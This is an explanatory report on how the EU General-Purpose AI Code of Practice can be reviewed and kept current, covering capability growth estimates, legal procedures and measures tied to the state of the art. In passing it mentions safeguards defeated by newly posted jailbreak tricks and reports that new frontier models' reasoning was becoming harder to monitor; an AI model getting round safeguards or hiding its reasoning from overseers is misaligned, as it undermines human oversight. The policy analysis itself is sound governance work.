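# Keeping AI safety codes of practice current: reviews, scientific panels and the retirement of outdated measures

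## Why AI safety codes go out of date

A code of practice for AI safety is a detailed document that turns the general duties in a law into technical steps. Companies choose whether to sign it. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the EU code). Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". The chapter sets out how the makers of these models should test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards the models need and how to report serious incidents. Each numbered requirement is a "measure", and a company that has signed is a "signatory".

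Measures in AI safety codes can become outdated within months because the models they apply to change that fast. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) traces the EU code to an old problem in regulating new technology. Very specific rules may be obsolete before they take effect, but companies cannot tell how to comply with vague ones.

### The layers of rule

The EU's way out was to put the lasting principles in one document and the perishable detail in others. Five layers matter for frontier AI:

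| Layer | Who can change it | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (the AI Act) | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Often years; less for a narrow amendment |
| Technical standard | European standards bodies | Often years |
| Code of practice | Independent experts and the Commission's AI Office, with companies and others commenting | About a year for the first version |
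| Official guidance | The Commission | Months |
| Company safety framework | The company | Whenever it decides to |

The statute, the AI Act, creates the legal duties and the fines. It took a little over three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force, in August 2024. It is deliberately broad. Developers of the riskiest models must assess systemic risks and use state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not list those methods. The Commission can adjust some details by "delegated act", a short legal instrument that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

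Technical standards would normally supply the missing detail. In Europe the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, but Soder and Prović point out that this process was far too slow for duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025. The EU code supplied the detail instead. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting, which took eleven months. Thirteen leading scientists wrote the code, and more than 1,000 participants commented over four rounds. A company may still use another way to show that it complies with the Act, but it can then expect closer scrutiny.

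The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI explain how it interprets the law. It consulted on them in spring 2025 and published them that July.

The lowest level is the safety framework, a company's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put a new version of its framework into effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one threshold in it, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. By early November, four months after the new version took effect, the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thought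 the company had already crossed it.

The layers that change fastest also have the least legal force, and the company itself writes the fastest-changing one. Moving detail into these layers therefore makes it quicker to update but leaves regulators with less control over it.

### Four ways a measure dates

A test can stop distinguishing between models because they pass nearly all of it. METR scores AI agents on a fixed set of software tasks, and since May 2026 its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates below 16 hours could also be very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a code required such a test, companies would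 still produce reports, but the results would hardly distinguish one strong model from another.

A numerical threshold can become outdated even if its wording doesn't change. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin say in *GPAI Code of Practice* that this applies to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, because better methods let smaller models do what once required larger ones.

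Safeguards, by contrast, stop working because people attack them. A filter that blocks the known tricks for getting weapons advice out of a model fails when somebody finds a new trick and posts it online.

Finally, a risk can appear that no measure in the code addresses. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin complain that the EU code does not deal with risks from internal models, which a company uses without releasing them. That gap matters more once such models do a large share of the company's own research.

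These problems need different remedies. A test that has become too easy needs a harder replacement, and an outdated number needs updating. Both are small edits that a code's maintainers could plan for. A safeguard that no longer works needs a quick response. Adding a missing risk requires new text and usually a debate about whether the risk is real.

### How far capability moves between reviews

If a capability doubles every *d* months and *T* months pass between two reviews of a code, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*) between reviews. The EU code's regular review comes at least every two years, which makes *T* = 24. The factor is then 2^(24/7), or about 11, if the capability doubles every seven months, and 2^6, or 64, if it doubles every four.

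The best-known candidate for *d* comes from METR. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which this chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much sooner.

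METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the method that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, estimates that AI models' time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026, METR published a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart that this update replaced.

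| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025, rounded) | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.6 | 48 times |
| 4 months (press account, November 2026) | 6 | 64 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.2 | about 300 times |

Because *d* is in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the projected growth. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 113 times down to 23 times over two years. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but changing a four-month doubling time by 10% either way still gives two-year growth ranging from 44 to 102 times.

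The formula also gives the interval that limits growth between reviews to a factor of *k*, which is *d* × log₂ *k*. With a four-month doubling time, limiting growth to fourfold requires a review every eight months, which is less time than the drafters needed to write the EU code. Growth also continues during drafting. If a review began after 24 months and the new text took another eleven, the old text would have been in use for 35 months, and growth would have reached a factor of about 430.

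All this relies on task length as a measure of capability, and it is an imperfect one in several ways. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily each time task length is multiplied by the same factor. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's newer task set, GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, so some of the speed of progress measured since 2023 probably comes from crossing the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

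The tasks are also limited to work that a computer can check and that requires no knowledge of a project's history. Progress is harder to assess on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

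Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone does not affect the calculation, which uses only the growth rate. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If this slower growth continued, the figures in the table would be too high for real work. Five months is a short period, however, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI figures, describes coding agents that are speeding up AI research but still perform unevenly.

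The formula could also give too low a factor, because it holds *d* fixed. If AI speeds up AI research, *d* may shrink between reviews. If *d* fell from four months to two after the first year, the 24 months would contain nine doublings instead of six, and the factor would be 512.

Rising capability affects some measures in a code more than others, so a 64-fold rise in task length does not make a code 64 times as outdated. A duty to name the person responsible for risk works much the same at any level of capability, but a test with a ceiling fails within a release or two of models reaching it. If task length grows at that rate, a two-year gap is long enough for models to pass several such ceilings. Even specialists find it hard to forecast when this will happen. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she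 already thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### Keeping up and holding still

Codes could be revised more often, and Muller and Teilhard De Chardin ask for a rigorous updating process, but frequent revision has drawbacks. Companies have to hire staff, build tests and sign contracts with outside evaluators to meet a requirement, and they will invest less in one that may be gone next year. A regulator that wants to fine a company must show which rule applied on which day and that the company broke it, which is harder when the rules change often. Each revision also gives the companies covered by the code a chance to argue for weaker requirements.

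Changing a measurement can change who falls under a rule. When METR moved to its newer task set, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of three hours or more, the revised test alone would have brought GPT-5 under it. METR considers the new set better, and it may well be right, but a company affected in this way would have had grounds to complain.

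Regulators have three basic ways to manage this conflict. One is a **scheduled review**, which falls due on a fixed date whatever has happened in the meantime. Companies can plan around it, and nobody has to prove that something is wrong before it starts. Its weakness, as in the calculation above, is that the date takes no account of how fast the technology is moving.

A **triggered review** starts in response to an event, such as an incident, a new capability or an expert warning. It can come at the right moment if the event is well defined and somebody notices it, but both are hard to ensure. A trigger set at a 20-hour time horizon would have looked sensible in 2025, but by May 2026 METR could no longer measure reliably at that level. Companies usually see the evidence first, and they have little reason to hurry a review that may bring them new duties.

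In expert flagging, independent specialists follow the models and the research, and warn the regulator when a measure no longer fits or a new danger appears. In the EU this is a task of the Scientific Panel, which has 60 appointed experts. The experts need access to what companies know, but that access can be partial even when a company cooperates. Naam objects, for example, that Anthropic made METR black out the most compelling evidence in its November 2026 report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. A warning does not change the code, so someone with authority over it must then open a triggered review or leave the matter for the next scheduled one.

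## How the EU's code of practice can be revised

No single body can change the EU code for the companies that have already signed it. The AI Office can open a review and organise the drafting, the Commission judges whether the new text is adequate, and each company then decides whether to sign. The AI Act covers this process in only a few lines, and most of the detail comes from questions and answers on the Commission's website.

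### The first drafting

A revision has only one precedent, the writing of the code itself. The AI Office launched the process in July 2024 and appointed the thirteen experts, none with a financial stake in the outcome, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European Commission (2024), in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts, in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening meeting. (Longer figures for the drafting count from the launch.)

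According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts drafting the code received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Commission puts the final totals at more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, along with 40 workshops. The code came out almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and companies had about three weeks to study it before their duties began. If the AI Office repeated this process every two years, it would be redrafting the code more than a third of the time.

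### The legal basis

Paragraph 8 of the EU AI Act's *Article 56* requires the AI Office, "as appropriate", to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the codes of practice", particularly as standards emerge. The AI Office can therefore bring people together and press them to update the text. The paragraph gives it no right to rewrite the code alone, and sets no interval, deadline or procedure for reviews.

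The preamble to the European Commission's third draft described the code as a possible bridge to a European standard, with updates to ease the transition. A future revision may therefore remove measures that a standard has replaced.

Recital 116 of the EU AI Act explains the purpose of the Act's article on codes of practice but creates no duties of its own. Under the recital, the AI Office "could" consult outside experts, including the Scientific Panel, when a code is drawn up, so the Panel has no guaranteed part in a revision.

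The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of delays and simplifications that amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps paragraph 8 of Article 56, the basis for reviewing a code, but replaces paragraph 6, which covers how a code is approved. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both assessed whether a code was adequate. Now the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It could approve a revised code over the Board's objections, though it would presumably have to explain why.

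The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure on which member states vote, and so "give it a general validity within the Union", in the original wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The article did not define what general validity would mean for a company that had not signed, but the power was one possible way to apply a revised code beyond its signatories.

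Under paragraph 9, the Commission may still issue common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules would apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. The same sentence of the paragraph covers the possibility that no code would be ready by 2 August 2025, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of the first code. It is debatable whether the Commission could use this power years later against a code it had once found adequate, but the wording does not rule it out.

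### From review to new text

In its FAQ for signatories, the European Commission gives three possible reasons for a formal update: developments in technology, changes in the risks, and experience with applying the Act. These are broad enough to cover every way a measure can become outdated. The AI Office "may" facilitate an update for any of these reasons but does not have to.

The Commission has made a firmer promise about scheduled reviews, which is that the AI Office "will review the code at least every two years". This interval comes from the Commission's questions and answers rather than the Act, so the Commission could change it by editing a web page. If the date passed without a review, a company or campaign group would have no obvious legal remedy. The AI Office could also review the code and decide to leave it unchanged.

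Reviewers need evidence of how the code has worked to judge whether it needs changing. Article 56 requires the Commission and the Board to monitor regularly whether signatories are achieving the code's objectives, and suggests using performance indicators to do so. The chairs left these indicators out of the third draft and told readers not to expect them in the final version. Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from companies' reports and their answers to the AI Office's questions. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Reviewers in 2027 would have less than a year of such answers to draw on.

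The AI Office "may propose a streamlined process" for drafting a revised code. The Commission has not explained what this would involve, and Article 56 sets few requirements for the process. The AI Office "may" invite companies and national authorities to take part, and civil society and academics "may support" the work. The article does not require three drafts, independent chairs or a minimum comment period, and no official text settles whether the original chairs would return.

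A shorter process would make the choice of participants more important, and that choice was already contentious in 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that members of the European Parliament objected to significant late changes in the final draft. They complained that Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most AI companies had reportedly received the full text.

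The Commission must assess whether a new text covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and publish the result. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commission found the first code adequate on 1 August 2025, only three weeks after its publication. The assessment left the code open to later monitoring and adaptation.

Finally, the Commission shares the new text with signatories "for their consideration" and invites them to sign it. They have to decide again whether to sign, even if the revision changes only one measure.

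### When a signatory refuses or withdraws

A signatory may decline the new text, and it may withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Act's duties still apply to it, as they do to companies that never signed. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

According to the European Commission, a company that does not adhere to the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests from the AI Office for information and for access to test its models.

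The gap analysis gives a revised code some influence even over companies that reject it. Suppose a new version required companies to test models they use only internally, and one company refused to sign for that reason. The AI Office could still ask what the company did instead. The Commission has not specified which version of the code a gap analysis should use, but the current one is the natural choice.

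No official text settles whether a company's 2025 signature would lapse if it declined the new code without withdrawing from the old one. The Commission could treat the old code as replaced, making the company a non-signatory. Or it could keep both versions in effect, for a transition period or for as long as it considered the old one adequate. Replacement seems more likely, because otherwise a company could keep the benefits of signing while ignoring every later improvement.

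The Commission has also not said how long signatories would have to decide, or how long they would then have to implement new measures. In the first year of the original code, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories might need a similar grace period for a demanding new security measure, but the Commission has not promised one in either set of questions and answers.

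Companies can sign individual chapters of the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company could presumably sign a revised transparency chapter and refuse a revised safety chapter, but there is no sign that it could sign up to only individual measures.

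Names can also leave the list without much notice. A company called Accexible was first on the European Commission's alphabetical list in April 2026 but was missing in September. The September list includes no explanation, and the company may have withdrawn or changed its name.

The need for new signatures gives the largest developers leverage over a revision. The chairs who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. If two or three of the leading ones refused to sign a revised chapter, it would no longer cover many of the most advanced models. Drafters therefore have a reason to avoid measures that these companies strongly oppose. To persuade them to sign, the Commission can point to the extra scrutiny that non-signatories face and, if its lawyers read paragraph 9 broadly, to the possibility of binding common rules.

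### What the chairs recommended

On the day of publication, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter issued a statement on what the Commission should do next. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, reproduces it. They wanted the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the code. By December 2026 it had adopted some of what they asked for:

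| Recommendation, July 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reviews on a regular cadence, such as every two years | Adopted, as "at least every two years" |
| Input from independent experts and others, but in less depth than the first drafting | Left open: the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process" |
| Emergency updates, effective immediately, in very rare cases | Absent from the Commission's published plans |
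| Continuing guidance on how to comply as technology develops | Adopted as an option, with some material published |
| A technical foresight unit in the AI Office | No public sign of a dedicated unit |

The chairs had already proposed the two-year interval before July, in an appendix to the third draft, along with guidance and emergency updates. The Commission's wording is slightly more flexible than theirs because "at least" allows an earlier review.

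The European Commission has followed its general guidelines with guidance on particular measures. For example, its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) covers the part of the code on who inside a company answers for risk. It analyses the legal meaning of four roles (risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and turns the analysis into a checklist. The report interprets the code without amending it. It appeared more than fifteen months after the code, so companies had already had to divide up these roles without it.

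The foresight unit was meant to track developments in frontier AI. The chairs praised the AI Office's staff but observed that urgent deadlines took up all their time, so that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Triggered reviews especially depend on such scanning.

The AI Office now does some of this work. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office presented a "stocktaking" of technological developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. A periodic briefing is useful, but it could come from staff who also have urgent enforcement work, which was the problem the chairs described.

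They also backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. The Omnibus has since required that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but it sets no number and leaves the EU's budget procedure unchanged.

### Emergency updates

In the appendix to the European Commission's third draft, the chairs proposed emergency updates only for preventing "an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm" or limiting its effects. An update would be issued quickly, and the AI Office would check afterwards whether it had been necessary. The chairs said they had not worked out the details, and asked for suggestions on who should have the authority to make these updates. In their July statement they asked for updates that "could become effective immediately", but still did not explain how this would work.

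Under the current texts, an emergency update could not bind a company that had signed only an earlier version. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that imposes no obligations of its own, and its procedure for updates requires a new signature. The third draft's preamble likewise allowed for updates "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign" them. An update could take effect immediately for companies that signed it right away, but the others could wait.

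A future version of the code could solve this with a clause in which signatories agree in advance to follow emergency updates from the moment of publication, perhaps for a limited period and with a right to withdraw. The recitals of the 2025 safety chapter contain no such agreement. Companies might hesitate to accept one because they would be promising to follow rules they had not seen.

Those recitals do contain a narrower form of advance consent. Signatories accept that the chapter is to be read "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", so new guidance can affect them without another signature. Suppose someone published a trick that made several leading models give usable weapons advice. An emergency update could add a measure requiring a specific test for it, but no company would have to sign the update. Guidance could instead explain that existing duties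 to keep safeguards effective already covered the trick, and this reading would apply to every signatory at once.

Guidance has to stay within the meaning of the code's text, however. If the AI Office used it to create a new requirement, a company could reasonably object that it never agreed to it. Guidance is therefore better suited to dealing with a safeguard that has stopped working than with a risk the code leaves out.

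In an emergency, the Commission could also use its powers under the Act. It can demand information, test a model, impose fines and ultimately have a model taken off the market, whether or not the company has signed the code. These powers target individual companies and models, whereas an emergency update would tell all signatories at once what they should do. The EU has no quick way to make such an instruction binding.

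### The first review date

The two-year deadline for reviewing the code falls on 10 July 2027 if counted from publication. The Commission has not specified whether to count from publication or from the start of the legal duties three weeks later, or whether the AI Office must finish a review by the deadline or only begin one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the code; the chairs name o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models |
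| 1 August 2025 | The Commission finds the code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus changes how the Commission approves codes |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties with fines |
| 24 August 2026 | First formal requests for information |
| December 2026 | The same three companies' strongest public models are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 |
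| 10 July 2027 | First review due, counting from publication |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

With seven months of the review period left, all three developers had therefore replaced the models that the chairs named. At the doubling times from the previous section, the length of task that models can handle would have grown about fivefold over these 17 months if it doubled every seven months, and about nineteenfold if it doubled every four. Because o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the market before August 2025, their makers have until August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act, so the first review of the code is due before its original examples have to comply.

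The Commission does not appear to have announced a revision, or a consultation on one, by early December 2026. In September, its main page on the code mentioned neither. Uuk's account of the November meetings of the AI Board and the Advisory Forum also mentions neither, although the Commission or the AI Office gave an update on technological developments at both.

A revision as extensive as the original drafting would have had to start around the beginning of October 2026 to produce a text by 10 July 2027. If no such revision has begun, the AI Office will need a much lighter process to meet that date. If it opens the review only in July 2027 and works at the original pace, companies will receive the new text in the spring of 2028.

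### Predictability and speed

The first code's release shows why companies want predictability. Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA Europe told IAPP that the final text was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, which would leave signatories with a heavier burden. He also said companies were "left in the dark" with little time before the rules applied. He was talking about the first code, but his complaint about time would apply even more strongly to an emergency update, which would allow no preparation. The chairs accepted part of this reasoning and gave predictability as their reason for a regular schedule.

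Civil society groups have argued for faster updates because they considered the code's initial standards low. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, observed that the draft code drew largely on companies' existing safety practices. For the time being, it expected the code to do more to help companies comply than to raise standards. It therefore welcomed both regular and emergency updates, which might produce an "iteratively stronger code".

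There is reason for caution about that hope, because redrafting can also weaken a code, as it did between the second and third drafts. The second draft would have required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where needed. The third required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, which the chairs explained fitted the Act better. A revision in 2027 would reopen such compromises, and large companies could refuse to sign.

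Some campaigners now put enforcement first. In November 2026, an open letter from three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to enforce the existing code fully. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also called for the EU to be able to verify what companies report, since the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Verification would also help a later revision, because reviewers who cannot check companies' reports will struggle to tell whether a measure is out of date or companies are not following it.

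The industry argument supports fixed review dates more than long gaps between reviews. Companies could plan for a review every July as easily as for one every second July, if it covered only details such as outdated tests and gave them time to adapt. The Commission's schedule of "at least every two years" already allows annual reviews. The main obstacle is that even a small correction to the text currently needs a new round of signatures.

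## How the EU code adapts without a change of text

The requirements of the Safety and Security chapter can also change while its text stays the same. Many of its measures refer to the state of the art instead of naming a method, so they become more demanding as research advances. Each signatory must also keep its safety framework up to date, along with a "Model Report" on the risks and safeguards of each model. The AI Office can influence how companies interpret the text, and it can hire outside experts to build better tests.

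### Measures tied to the state of the art

Under Measures 3.2 to 3.4, a company analyses a risk by testing the model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, working out how these could lead to harm (risk modelling), and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the methods for each step must be "at least state-of-the-art". Measure 3.2 lists examples of tests, such as sets of questions, attacks by hired testers, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but it leaves the choice to the company. If researchers publish a clearly better test of how much a model helps people with biological weapons, companies have to take account of it even though the code's text hasn't changed.

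An appendix applies the same standard to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities before measuring them. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. If they learn to get more out of a model by giving it better tools, the company's testers must learn to do the same.

The wording for safeguards is different. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "appropriate", which under the glossary can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They must also be robust enough under attack, so even a modern filter may no longer comply if a new trick defeats it.

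New risks can enter in a similar way. The chapter names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must also look for others, taking into account what the AI Office and the Scientific Panel tell them. A fifth risk could appear in their assessments without a revision of the code. Signatories must treat the four named risks as systemic, but they decide for themselves whether any other risk is.

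### Who sets the standard

The glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best available at the time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

These definitions are partly circular, because the companies that have to meet the standard also set its baseline by accepting methods as best practice. If they all dropped an expensive test, it would stop being best practice, and the state of the art would only have to go beyond the practices that remained. The group has perhaps 5 to 15 companies, so a few large ones could cause such a shift.

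The definition is not fully circular because it refers to research, which includes work by universities, government institutes and non-profits. A company would struggle to defend its test as state-of-the-art if an independent laboratory had published one that found more. Read literally, the definition also raises standards without limit, because once every company has adopted a method, it is best practice and the state of the art must go beyond it. No method could then satisfy the code for long. It makes more sense to treat a method as state-of-the-art until research produces something better, but the glossary does not settle this.

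It is hard even to establish what companies accept. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with excerpts from leading companies' public documents. This catalogue is a useful record of best practice, but it covers what companies have published, which may differ from what their staff do.

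*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risks are difficult to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It links this to the considerable discretion that the current rules leave to companies. That discretion is a drawback of not naming a method. A code that prescribed one test would produce comparable results, but only until the test became too easy.

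A company can follow the code's structure and still fall short of its requirement that a safety framework be state-of-the-art. METR (2025) published a sample framework drawn mainly from the chapter, with example wording and blanks to fill in, but warned that it did not believe the sample was state-of-the-art.

The opposite danger is that companies have to run every newly published test. To prevent this, the recitals make the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces a study of how evaluations can give meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden. The AI Office, which will use this research to judge companies, co-authored the study.

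No official body keeps a list of state-of-the-art methods, so each company first judges for itself which methods qualify. Under Measure 10.1, it must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks, and the Office can then challenge that choice.

### Frameworks and Model Reports

Measure 1.3 combines a scheduled review with a triggered one. A signatory must assess its safety framework every 12 months, counted from the release of its model. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that it is not following it. The examples of such grounds include:

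- a major change in how the company develops models
- serious incidents or near misses, including ones that involve similar models from other companies
- safeguards that have become much less effective, or are likely to
- new capabilities or tendencies in a model

The assessment must cover the next 12 months as well as the past. If the company has departed from its framework, it must record when and why, and plan a remedy if this could happen again.

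The framework also contains "risk tiers", levels of capability at which the company needs stronger safeguards. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so when a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define another. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and explain its assumptions.

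Measure 7.6 requires a company to update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about threefold in six months, eightfold in the year between framework assessments, and 64-fold in the two years between reviews of the code.

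A company may skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. But an unchanged model can still become more dangerous, for instance if attackers find a new way round its safeguards. In that case only the general duty to update applies, and it depends on the company noticing the problem and considering it serious enough. The company may also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

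Measure 7.5 is meant to keep the AI Office informed of changes that affect more than one model. A Model Report must include information on whether the model materially changes the risk landscape, for example through a new way of improving capabilities, a much more efficient design, or reasoning that humans find harder to read. Harder-to-read reasoning became topical in November 2026. According to Uuk, the Commission's questions about that year's safety incidents included asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

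Such reports could help the AI Office decide when to review the code. But companies submit them only when they release a model or update a report, so the regulator may not learn of a discovery inside a laboratory until months later.

### When a test stops working

Suppose a company's three latest models score 95%, 96% and 97% on its test of dangerous biological knowledge. Experts who work with the models agree that the newest is far more capable than the oldest. The company's staff have just realised that the test no longer distinguishes between the models.

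The company's obligations depend on how it used the test. If it argued in its Model Report that the model was too weak to help with a biological weapon, a score near the maximum leaves that argument without support. Measure 7.6 lists developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations" as grounds for an update. External validity is how well test results predict what the model does in the real world. The measure also covers any other reason to think that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, and this ground fits a test with a ceiling better. If the company had instead assumed that the model was dangerous and relied on its safeguards, the test's failure might not trigger an update.

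Assuming that it does, these duties follow:

| What the company must do | Measure | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the full risk assessment, with state-of-the-art tests | 1.2, 3.2 | No fixed date |
| Update the Model Report and add a changelog | 7.6 | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Give the AI Office the updated report | 7.7 | Five business days after confirming it |
| Assess the framework, if the failed test undermines it | 1.3 | No fixed date, but at the latest in the yearly assessment |
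| Update the framework if necessary and add a changelog | 1.3 | "Without undue delay" |
| Give the AI Office the updated framework | 1.4 | Five business days after confirming it |
| Document its tests, and its reasons for the methods it relies on | 10.1 | Whenever the AI Office asks |

The framework is affected if one of its risk tiers depends on the test, because the code requires tiers to be measurable and the company could no longer measure that one.

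The only short deadlines in the table start when the company "confirms" a document, meaning that it has given its own internal approvals. The slower work, testing the model, comes before that. Under the appendix on testing, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model too, and a public call for them might stay open for another 20 business days. If the call and the evaluations ran one after the other, eight weeks would pass before the company could finish the report. The code does not specify whether the model may stay on the market unchanged in the meantime. But if the new assessment finds the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

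The documentation requirements are stronger than the timetable. The updated report must contain all relevant test results, show how scores compare across versions of the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could compare a company's reports and notice that scores were bunching near the top, even if the company had not pointed it out. Each changelog must explain how and why the document changed. The company must also keep its detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after releasing the model.

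A test that nearly every model passes can also undermine the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, which frees a company from needing outside evaluators and six-monthly reports. A company can claim the exemption if a new model scores no higher than an earlier, safe one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. On such a test, a much stronger model could meet this condition. The code guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be at least state-of-the-art and that the company know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Both requirements depend on the company admitting it when its staff realise that a benchmark is outdated or that the new model is riskier.

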